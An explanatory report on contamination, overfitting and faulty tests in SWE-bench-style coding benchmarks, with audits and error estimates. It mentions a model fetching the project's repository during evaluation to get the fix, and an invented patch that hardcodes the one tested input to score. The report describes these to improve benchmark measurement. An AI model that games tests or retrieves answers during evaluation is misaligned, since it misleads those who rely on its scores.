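# Contamination, overfitting and task filtering in coding benchmarks built from GitHub issues and pull requests

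## How a coding benchmark is made from a project's history

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare how many each AI model can solve. Since late 2023, the best-known benchmarks have come from the recorded history of real software projects. The builder finds a bug that a project's developers fixed and restores the project to its state just before the fix. The builder then gives a model the original bug report and grades its repair with the tests the developers wrote for their own. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *SWE-bench*, and most later benchmarks copy it with changes. AI companies quote the scores when they release a model. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), the company also relies on such results in decisions about safety and deployment.

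This method saves the builder from having to invent problems and solutions, but it has two weaknesses. The developers wrote their tests to check one particular change, not to evaluate other solutions, and the fix is on the public internet. A model's score can therefore be too low if correct fixes fail the tests, or too high if incorrect fixes pass or the model was trained on the original fix.

### From a pull request to a task

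Most of these projects keep their code on GitHub, a website for hosting software. A project's repository contains its code and the full record of changes to it, each of which is called a commit. An issue is a bug report or feature request. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers discuss and, if they accept it, merge into the main version. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and check the results. Developers who fix a bug often add a test that would have caught it, and benchmarks of this kind depend on those tests.

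Jimenez and colleagues chose 12 open-source projects, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn, from the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023. They downloaded all 93,139 pull requests from these projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that named an issue they resolved in their text or commit messages (for instance "fixes #24"), and that edited at least one file with a word such as "test" in its path. This left 11,407 candidates.

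The pull request then supplies every part of the task. The snapshot is the repository at the commit where the pull request branched off, just before the fix. The description comes from the linked issues, excluding comments made after the first commit of the fix because they might reveal the solution. A script splits the pull request's changes by file path into two patches, which are text files listing the lines to remove and add. The test patch contains the changes to test files, including the hidden tests. The gold patch contains all other changes and serves as the reference solution. The model receives the description and the snapshot, but neither patch.

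The builders then check that the task works. They install the snapshot, apply the test patch alone, run the affected test files and record each result. They then add the gold patch and run the same files again. A test that fails without the gold patch and passes with it is a fail-to-pass test. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which detects damage to behaviour that already worked. The builders discard any candidate that has no fail-to-pass test or that fails to install or run. Jimenez and colleagues also discarded candidates whose tests, before the fix, stopped with errors about missing names. Such errors suggest that the tests call a function that only the gold patch creates, and whose name nobody could guess from the issue.

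| Stage of the SWE-bench funnel | Pull requests left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests of the 12 projects | 93,139 | 100% |
| Merged, resolves an issue, edits a test file | 11,407 | 12.2% |
| Installs and runs, no missing-name errors, at least one fail-to-pass test | 2,294 | 2.5% |

In general, about half of the candidates failed to install or run, and the checks on the test results removed more. More than half of the candidates from the HTTP library Requests survived (44 of 84), against 7% of those from the code checker Pylint (57 of 787). Django supplies 850 tasks, 37% of the benchmark, while the small web framework Flask supplies 11. The median task has a description of 140 words and a code base of almost 1,900 files. Its gold patch changes about 15 lines, usually inside one function, and its hidden tests consist of one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

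Getting an old version of a project to install and run its tests is the slow part, and people did it by hand for SWE-bench. Later builders automated it. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, had a language model read each project's installation files and write the set-up instructions, which produced a working installation for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. They narrowed about 450,000 pull requests to 153,400 candidates and then to 21,336 tasks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, made the package installer ignore any version released after the date of the snapshot, because newer versions often break old code. They also repeated the before-and-after check several times to exclude tests with erratic results.

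Other benchmarks have changed SWE-bench's method. *Multi-SWE-bench* (ByteDance, 2025) runs a project's full test suite, whereas SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed and so misses damage elsewhere in the project. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) starts from pairs of consecutive commits. People write each task's description and include a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of functions and classes.

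### The scoring rule

To grade a model's patch, the evaluation software resets the repository to the snapshot, applies the test patch and the model's patch, and runs the tests. The patch resolves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A missing test counts as a failure, as does a patch that still cannot be applied after one automatic attempt to repair its format. The resolution rate over *N* tasks is (*s₁* + … + *s_N*) / *N*, where *sᵢ* is 1 if task *i* is resolved and 0 otherwise.

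Take an invented task. A small library has a function that turns text into minutes. A user reports in an issue that "1h30m" gives 60 instead of 90, because the function stops reading after the first unit. The developer who fixes this also makes the function raise an error on unknown units such as "5x", for which it used to return 0. The hidden tests then contain two fail-to-pass tests, F1 ("1h30m" gives 90) and F2 ("5x" raises an error), and three pass-to-pass tests, P1 ("2h" gives 120), P2 ("45m" gives 45) and P3 (empty text gives 0). Suppose four models submit these patches:

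| Patch | F1 | F2 | P1 | P2 | P3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads all units; error on unknown units | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| B: reads all units; still returns 0 for unknown units | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| C: reads all units; error on unknown units and on empty text | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0 |
| D: returns 90 for the exact text "1h30m"; error on unknown units; otherwise unchanged | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 |

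Patch C deserves its zero because it breaks something that used to work. Patch B also gets zero, but unfairly, since it does everything the user asked for and fails on F2, which tests unstated behaviour. Patch D gets a point even though it still turns "2h15m" into 120, because the tests are weak and try only one combined duration. If F2 had also required a particular wording of the error message, it would have been overly strict, and patch A would probably have failed too. As it is, patches A and D score, although A and B are the two that deserve to.

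*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task as one whose hidden tests pass every patch that meets the description and fail all others. The before-and-after check confirms only that the developers' own patch passes and that an untouched snapshot fails. It doesn't show what happens to any other patch a model might write. The developers had no reason to consider other patches, because they had only one fix to test. OpenAI also traces the problem to how projects work, noting that maintainers and contributors write issues, code and tests for one another, often over a long discussion, and that the three may not fit together as a self-contained exam question.

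The all-or-nothing rule had little effect on early models' scores. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 patches written by Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Of these, 110 resolved their task, 61 did not resolve it but passed at least one fail-to-pass test, and 907 passed none of those tests.

### Contamination, memorization, test-time leakage and overfitting

Even flawless tests can't show how a model arrived at its patch. Four things can raise a score without improving the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, and people often confuse them with one another.

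Contamination is the presence of a task's description, fix or tests in a model's training data. Memorization is the model's ability to reproduce specific content from that data. Contamination makes memorization possible, but it can also help a model that has not memorized the task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. The students may not memorize the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

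Test-time leakage occurs when a model gets access to the fix during the evaluation itself, and it can happen without contamination. A model with a network connection can look up a fix that developers merged yesterday. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 downloaded the repository of the project it was supposed to repair in 25 of 642 runs with an open network. They then cut off the network, which they note stops retrieval but does not affect memorization.

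Overfitting means gains on a benchmark's tasks that do not carry over to comparable new tasks. It can happen even if the model has never seen any of the fixes. The suspected cause is usually the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. A team that tries dozens of prompts and tool designs on the same few hundred tasks, and keeps whichever scores best, will partly fit its scaffold to the quirks of those tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that developers often tune scaffolds on subsets of SWE-bench.

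These problems need different remedies. Tasks newer than a model's training cutoff address contamination, and therefore memorization of the fix, but a model with network access could still look the fix up. Blocking network access prevents that, but it doesn't prevent tuning on the benchmark. To check for overfitting, a tester needs comparable tasks that nobody has tuned on, so Deng and colleagues keep 858 tasks from separate repositories private.

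A fixed set of public snapshots is open to all of these problems. The fix for each task appears a few commits later in the project's public history, and release notes and online discussion may repeat it. SWE-bench takes its tasks from projects whose licences allow free use, and Deng and colleagues observe that permissively licensed code is a prime candidate for the large collections of web text on which companies train their models. Jimenez and colleagues copied the repositories so that nobody could later alter a snapshot. The copies keep the complete commit history, which helps reproducibility but can expose the fixes. Dan and colleagues recount that the software images for SWE-bench, and later those for SWE-Bench Pro, contained future commits with the fix in them. These problems grow over time, since each new model has a later training cutoff and each team runs the same tasks again. Jimenez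 and colleagues foresaw this and proposed adding tasks more recent than any model under test, but Zhang and colleagues remark that nobody had updated SWE-bench by May 2025.

### The main benchmarks and their early scores

Six benchmarks appear repeatedly in the evidence. Most of the later ones try to address a fault in SWE-bench by having people screen the tasks, covering other programming languages, regularly adding new tasks or using private code.

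- SWE-bench (October 2023): 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects.
- SWE-bench Verified (August 2024): 500 SWE-bench tasks that passed a screening by professional developers, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes.
- Multi-SWE-bench (April 2025): 1,632 tasks from 39 repositories in seven languages other than Python.
- SWE-rebench (May 2025): a benchmark of 294 recent Python tasks, drawn from the pool of 21,336; the public listing by Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, gives 860 tasks in June 2026, with monthly additions.
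- SWE-bench-Live (May 2025): 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, all from issues opened since 2024; a later version of *SWE-bench Goes Live!* counts 1,890 tasks from 223 repositories.
- SWE-Bench Pro (September 2025): 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, of which 731 are public, 858 are held out and 276 come from the private code of start-up companies. Its second version (October 2026) repairs the public part and cuts it to 642 tasks.

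In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench. A keyword search picked some files and the model wrote one patch from them, without being able to explore the repository or run anything. Even when given exactly the files that the real fix had edited, it resolved only 4.8%. SWE-agent, an early scaffold that let a model work through a repository step by step, raised the score to 12.47%, according to the SWE-bench website. In August 2024 OpenAI measured GPT-4o at 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 16% on the original benchmark. Both runs used the same scaffold, so the difference came entirely from the change of tasks.

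The top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On the repaired version, Claude Opus 5 resolves 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%). Dan and colleagues warn against reading small gaps between the strongest systems as differences in ability.

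## Why the tests can misjudge a solution

Hidden tests will reject some correct patches if they check a detail on which correct fixes can differ, and they will accept a wrong patch if its mistake affects only inputs they don't cover. The tests for a single task can have both problems, as in the invented example above.

Hiding the tests can be fair if the task states the requirements they check. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, distinguishes hiding test instances from hiding requirements. If a task asks for a program that reads every valid file in the JSON data format, a hidden test may use any such file, however odd. But if the task asks for JSON and CSV, a hidden test that needs a third format, YAML, adds a requirement that the model had no way of knowing. So does a test that accepts only one exact message when the task just asks for an error log. Developers' tests often contain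 such requirements because the developers already knew what their fix would do.

### Correct patches that fail the tests

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks, serious enough to make a task extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked behaviour that the task description did not state in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other faults.

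The task pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. One of Pylint's tools, pyreverse, draws diagrams of the classes in a project. In the issue, a user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in code that declare what kind of value a variable holds, and asks for the diagram to show "a : String". The developers' fix includes a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though the issue never mentions it. If a model puts the same logic in a function with another name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file can run. SWE-bench had a filter meant to discard tasks with errors of this kind, and three reviewers later screened each task for SWE-bench Verified, but neither step removed this one.

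The tests for sympy-18199 check behaviour that the task's description doesn't mention. Sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has a function `nthroot_mod` that finds the whole numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *p* divides *a*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but a user reported that the function leaves it out. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also resolved two other issues and extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. The task's description contains only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two issues.

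Some tests require a particular value that the issue doesn't specify. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives the example of django-16667, in which a date field crashes if someone submits an extremely large year. The only requirement in the issue is that the field should not crash, but the test passes only if the field returns exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns whatever the user submitted, as the field already does for other invalid dates, also stops the crash but fails the test.

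OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. About 82 tasks in the sample were faulty, which is 16% of all 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and a model can sometimes pass an overly strict test by guessing what it requires. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks are flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers had merged every fix. But a merged fix is evidence that the gold patch is good, not that the tests accept other good patches.

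Aggarwal and Hu estimated the share of faulty tasks in the whole of SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, without the gold patch or the repository. They asked each model whether every reasonable correct fix would pass the tests, and flagged the task if both answered no. This criterion covers both overly strict tests and tests of behaviour the description doesn't mention. On 206 tasks already classed as faulty or sound from earlier evidence, the method flagged 89% of the faulty tasks and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%). It also flagged 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% were broken.

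The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, against 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could simply be harder, so the failed patches were retested with looser requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements that the descriptions did not support, and 61% of the 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests then passed.

Looser tests will pass more patches even if the original tests were fair. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. Some of the 61% that passed on flagged tasks are therefore probably wrong too, and Aggarwal and Hu treat the gain in scores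 as an upper bound. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so its agreement with the flags is not independent evidence. Still, the difference between 61% and 29% is large enough to suggest that the flagged tests reject many correct patches.

Faulty tests can also change the order of the leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified, whose scores are very close. When Aggarwal and Hu count every patch that passed the loosened tests as a success, 28 of the top 30 submissions change rank, by up to ten places.

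### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Tests check a limited number of inputs, so a wrong patch can pass them all. Finding such patches requires another standard of correctness, and researchers have mostly used the gold patch.

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches with which GPT-4, running in the SWE-agent scaffold, had passed every test of a SWE-bench task. Three researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch manually and settled disagreements by discussion. They attributed 78 of the successes (31.08%) to weak tests. Of these 78 patches, 37 were incomplete, 32 were incorrect, and 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch. In another 82 cases, the issue or the comments on it had given away the solution. Excluding both groups lowered the resolution rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

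These results are for a model from 2023, and the method was rough. A patch can edit a different file from the gold patch and still be right. One of the paper's examples of an incorrect fix is also doubtful. The task was to make an ordered set reversible. The paper calls the model's patch incorrect because it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary. But in Python, reversing a dictionary also gives its keys in reverse order.

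In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the 877 patches generated by three coding tools that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They first ran all of each project's tests, not just the test files that the pull request had changed, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the gold patch passed. Counting these as failures lowered the tools' resolution rates by 4.5 percentage points on average. For example, a patch for django-13279 was supposed to restore an old format for encoding session data. It passed the hidden tests but failed an existing test of the matching decoder in another file.

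Running more of the developers' tests can't reveal a mistake that none of them covers. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model compare each patch with the gold patch and write new tests that pass with one and fail with the other. They ran each test 20 times with each patch to exclude erratic results. They found a difference in behaviour from the gold patch in 29.6% of the 877 patches.

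A difference is not always a mistake, because the issue may not specify the behaviour. Of 77 differing patches inspected by hand, 22 were judged certainly wrong and 4 correct, while the other 51 could not be decided. The difference came from an extra change by the model in 21 of the 77 cases, and from an omission in only 4. Half of the 22 wrong patches made the requested change but broke something else. In sympy-22714, creating an ordinary point while automatic evaluation is off produces a false error saying that the coordinates are imaginary. One patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation is off, so the program also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates, a case that no hidden test covers.

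Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 11% of the accepted patches were wrong and that the three tools' scores were about 6 points too high. The estimate is cautious because they counted none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong.

To find tasks with insufficient tests, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write additional tests, ran these on the gold patch and on the accepted patches, and reviewed every disagreement by hand. They found 26 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 accepted patches that models had produced for these tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. One of the tasks, seaborn-3010, is to make a plotting library fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test covers only data with missing values in both *x* and *y*. One accepted patch removes missing values from *x* and *y* separately and stops with an error if the two lists then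 differ in length, so it fails when only *x* has a missing value.

*UTBoost* also found a fault in the parser that SWE-bench uses to extract test names from the test output. The parser made mistakes when an entry ran over two lines. For one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362", a line of description, as a test name. Such mistakes affected the test lists for 271 of the 500 tasks. Most did no harm, but a corrected parser showed that 79 accepted patches had actually failed. Together, the new tests and the corrected parser overturned 169 acceptances across 45 leaderboard entries. The top entry lost 1.4 points and dropped into a tie for first place.

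This effect is small, perhaps because GPT-4o didn't write very demanding tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method. Language models wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 submissions (19.78%), which lowered the submissions' scores by 14.56 points on average. The leading submission fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

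Strengthened tests can be too strict. The task in django-10973 is to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five accepted patches omit this step and fail a new test in *SWE-ABS* that supplies a password that isn't text. *SWE-ABS* counts all 25 as wrong, but the request concerned only how the password is passed, and a maintainer might well disagree. *SWE-ABS* tries to limit this problem by having a language model loosen any new test that depends on details of the gold patch.

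*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that an adversarial audit overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. This figure needs the same caution, because the audit searched for inputs on which a patch and the gold patch behave differently, and so also counts harmless differences. Wang and colleagues found a similar rate, 29.6%, with a similar standard, and could confirm as errors fewer than a third of the cases they inspected.

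### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Another way to check the tests is to ask the people who decide what goes into a project. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 model-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the hidden tests. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch and, if not, why. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one.

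The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches and accepted only 68% of them, even though the projects had merged every one. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the gold patches would score 100%. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

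Only some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. The maintainers rejected others because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the hidden tests can't check and the task descriptions don't mention. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after a review. METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and suggests that better prompting might solve many of the quality problems. Its result is more useful as a warning against assuming that a model that scores 60% can resolve 60% of real issues unaided.

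In the same study, the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one task, far fewer than OpenAI's audit or Aggarwal and Hu's work would suggest. But the sample is small and includes patches by models from 2024, which probably failed many tasks because their patches were wrong. The tasks were also chosen differently, since OpenAI looked only at tasks that a stronger model could not reliably solve, and Aggarwal and Hu reran patches on tasks they had already flagged.

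### Faulty environments and erratic tests

Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or Python version. Other tests are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code.

The simplest way to find such faults is to submit the gold patches, which ought to score 100%. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* describes ten such runs on SWE-bench Verified. The testers used a clean environment outside their internal network to rule out the network as the cause of the failures. The gold patches for 491 tasks passed in all ten runs, two more passed in nine, and seven never passed. The average score was 98.56%, so differences between models that score above about 98% in that environment would mean very little.

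Faults of this kind mostly lower scores, because a patch fails the task if even one test fails by accident. The median SWE-bench task has 52 hidden tests. If each failed at random once in a thousand runs, a correct patch would fail the task about 5% of the time.

### Which way the net error runs

On the available figures, the scores of the top submissions to SWE-bench Verified are probably somewhat too high. *SWE-ABS* and the study by Aggarwal and Hu both used the 30 leading submissions, though perhaps not exactly the same ones. In *SWE-ABS*, these submissions resolved an average of 368 of the 500 tasks (73.6%), but 73 of those solutions failed stronger tests. Aggarwal and Hu found that looser tests would add 33 to 60 resolved tasks per submission, with a median of 45. Applying both corrections leaves about 340 tasks, or 68%, so the original average would be between 5 and 6 percentage points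 too high.

Both corrections may be too large, since the stronger tests probably reject some correct patches and the looser tests accept some wrong ones. The difference between the corrections is small by comparison, and it could disappear or change sign if one correction were much less accurate than the other. Other benchmarks provide some support for the same direction. *Veritas* (2026) audits the graders of six benchmarks for AI agents and finds that they err in both directions, but are more often too lenient. In 36 of 106 tasks from DeepSWE, one of the six, the grader still gave full marks to the gold patch after the auditors removed one block of its changes.

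The net error also depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model writes a correct patch for a share *c* of the tasks, and the tests reject a correct patch with probability *r* and accept a wrong one with probability *a*. Its expected resolution rate is then *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*, so the error is (1 − *c*)*a* − *cr*. The tests can therefore overstate the score of a weak model, which writes many wrong patches that may pass, and understate the score of a strong model, which writes many correct patches that may be rejected. With invented values of 10% for *r* and 20% for *a*, a model that is right on 30% of the tasks scores 41%, and one that is right on 90% scores 83%. The error changes from positive to negative at *c* = *a*/(*a* + *r*), which is two-thirds in this example.

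Real tasks do not all share the same *r* and *a*, but the results of Aggarwal and Hu fit this pattern. They flagged 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the top submissions resolve, and 85% of the tasks that no top submission resolves. So as models improve, overly strict tests and tests of unstated behaviour account for a larger share of the remaining failures. OpenAI began its audit after the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

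METR's data weakly suggest the opposite trend. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year less than the test scores, which would mean the tests increasingly overrate the models. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The maintainers judged the quality of the code as well as its correctness.

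Contamination can help a strong model pass overly strict tests that would otherwise push its score below its true level. A model that has memorized the original fix may reproduce the function name or return value such a test requires, where an equally capable model that hasn't seen the fix would fail. OpenAI became suspicious of its own GPT-5.2 when the model solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible.

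## Finding, repairing and discarding faulty tasks

It makes sense to start quality control with the checks that take the least effort. Running the hidden tests on patches whose results are already known takes only computer time. A person or a language model has to read the tests and the description to decide whether they fit, and some faults appear only when somebody tries to solve the task. The builder must then repair or discard each faulty task.

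### Execution checks

The gold patch must pass all the hidden tests, and an empty patch, which changes nothing, must fail. If the gold patch fails, a correct patch from a model will probably fail too. If the empty patch passes, a model can get the point without fixing anything. Builders already run both checks when they collect a task, but a single run can mislead them, because a flaky test that happens to fail without the gold patch and pass with it looks the same as a real fail-to-pass test.

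*SWT-Bench* (2024), which reuses the original SWE-bench tasks to study how well models write tests, excluded 311 of the 2,294 tasks because their gold patches did not run cleanly or did not pass reliably. In some Django tasks, web requests occasionally returned a server error unrelated to the patch. In Sphinx, the tool that runs the tests blocked other programs that the tests needed. In Sympy, slow tests timed out.

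The outcome can also depend on the machine. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI reports results for only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. Anyone who runs the benchmark therefore needs to repeat the check on their own machines.

*SWE-Bench++* (2025) is a system for generating benchmarks automatically. It builds each task's container (a sealed copy of the software environment) three times and drops the task if any build fails to start. It then runs the gold patch three times in separate containers and keeps the task only if every test gives the same result each time.

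Running tests three times catches only the flakiest ones. A test that fails 20% of the time has a 49% chance of failing at least once in three runs, and an 89% chance in ten. A test that fails 1% of the time has a 3% chance in three runs and only an 18% chance in 20, the number of runs Wang, Pradel and Liu used to exclude flaky tests from their study.

Some tests give consistent results for the gold patch but not for other patches, so rerunning the gold patch won't reveal the problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, gave inconsistent results for the same patch. Two of these tasks involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The gold patches sort the items and always pass, but some of the models' patches leave them unsorted and pass only when the items happen to come out in the expected order.

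The grading software can also reject a patch because of the files it edits. One SWE-Bench Pro task changes how users configure a function of Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. A correct patch also updates an example configuration file, but the hidden test patch edits the same file. Dan and colleagues report that the old grading software could not apply the test patch on top of the model's version, so correct patches failed before any test ran. Two models failed 44 runs because of such conflicts.

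Execution checks also can't show whether the tests are fair. For example, pylint-4551 passes these checks even though its tests require a function name that isn't in the issue.

### Human screening

In 2024, OpenAI organised the best-known human screening to create SWE-bench Verified. It recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. They first had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them that this kind of benchmark assumes the issue is sufficiently well specified.

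The reviewers rated the description and the fail-to-pass tests of each task on a scale from 0 to 3. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, summarise the labels roughly as follows:

| Label | Description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The requirements are clear | Every reasonable solution passes |
| 1 | Details are missing, but an experienced developer can infer a sensible solution | Most solutions pass, though unusual ones may fail |
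| 2 | The text is vague and allows several readings | Several reasonable solutions fail |
| 3 | A solution is nearly impossible without more information | The tests are far too narrow or too broad for the issue |

Three people reviewed each task independently, and OpenAI used the most severe of their labels, so a 2 or 3 from any reviewer on either question was enough to remove a task. Reviewers could also report other major problems in a free-text field.

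By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had unclear descriptions and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. Many had both faults. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept 500 of these, taking as many as possible that would need more than an hour's work and choosing the rest at random.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with scikit-learn-14520. A user noticed that one function ignores its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The test requires the function to issue a warning that the setting is obsolete, in the exact wording the developers agreed on while discussing the pull request. A model would have to guess that the developers wanted to retire the setting rather than make it work, and then guess the exact wording of the warning.

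Such screening is expensive. Oliva and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified took 2,265 hours of work and cost more than $170,000, assuming 20 minutes per review and counting a moderator as a fourth reader. They also tried the same procedure with seven software-engineering researchers on 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym. This took 882 hours over seven weeks, and everyone involved reported burnout.

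The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and researchers usually want at least 0.67. Oliva and colleagues calculate 0.24 for the reviewers' ratings of the descriptions and 0.41 for their ratings of the tests. Oliva's own team never reached 0.67 either. Under OpenAI's rule, most disagreements led to the removal of a task, so the screening probably discarded many sound tasks, and OpenAI itself said the screening was likely to be overzealous.

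But the screening also let many faulty tasks through. OpenAI's February 2026 audit found faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks it examined. Part of the reason is that three reviewers can all miss a fault. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tasks are faulty and each reviewer notices 60% of the faults. All three will miss about 6% of them, or 38 tasks. If the screening keeps all 400 sound tasks, about 9% of the remaining tasks will be faulty. The share will be higher if the reviewers tend to overlook the same faults, or if they also remove sound tasks.

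The scale let some faults through by design. Tasks with label 1 stayed in, even though their tests might reject an unusual but correct solution. Reviewers rated tests only on whether they would reject valid solutions and could report weak tests only in the free-text field, so it isn't surprising that later studies found so many weak tests.

Reviewers also made mistakes by OpenAI's own standards. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), two authors reread the tasks on which all three reviewers had agreed. They removed 148 of 981 tasks from the set with test labels and 34 of 1,110 from the set with description labels. In most cases, reviewers had approved tests that require an exact error message the description never gives, or descriptions that put essential information behind a web link. In one Django task, for example, the issue asks for readable error messages from a group of commands,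 but the test compares a whole line of output word for word.

Other faults can't be found by reading only the issue, the gold patch and the tests. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, also read the discussions, code reviews and related pull requests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They found that in 68 tasks (13.6%) the pull request did not properly match the issue. The most common reason, in 30 tasks, was that the developers' fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug. For example, the gold patch for sympy-13852 fixed the reported problem and its tests passed at the time, but it made some tests fail at random, and the developers had to correct it later.

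Not all 68 mismatches make the score wrong. In django-12125, an earlier pull request had already fixed part of the problem, so the model only has to do the rest. That may make the task easier, but the tests can still be fair. Conversely, Wang, Xu and He put only one task in their category for exact wording that the issue doesn't mention, whereas Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 tasks for requirements that a reasonable fix might not meet. The estimates for SWE-bench Verified differ partly because the researchers counted different things.

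### Screening by language models

SPICE, a tool built by Oliva and colleagues, uses a language model to answer OpenAI's two questions about each task, and also estimates the effort the task requires. For the question about the description, the model gets a checklist drawn from the explanations that OpenAI's reviewers wrote. For the question about the tests, it also gets the patches and a summary of the repository. SPICE runs each question three times and takes the majority answer. Assessing 1,000 tasks this way costs about $5.10, compared with roughly $100,000 for human reviewers.

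On 110 tasks, the best models of the time agreed with the majority of OpenAI's reviewers on 87.3% of descriptions and 68.5% of tests. Oliva and colleagues also had members of their own team check a sample of 48, and they accepted 93.5% of the labels for descriptions but only 60% of those for tests. SPICE was often too strict. When a test label was wrong, SPICE's three explanations for it tended to contradict one another, so a benchmark builder could send tasks with inconsistent explanations to a person for review.

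These results come from 2025 models, but better models alone haven't solved the problem. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* gives the example of django-15869, a task to deprecate the `length_is` template filter. The gold patch makes the filter emit a warning, and the test requires the warning's exact text, which the issue does not give. Human reviewers had rejected the test for this reason.

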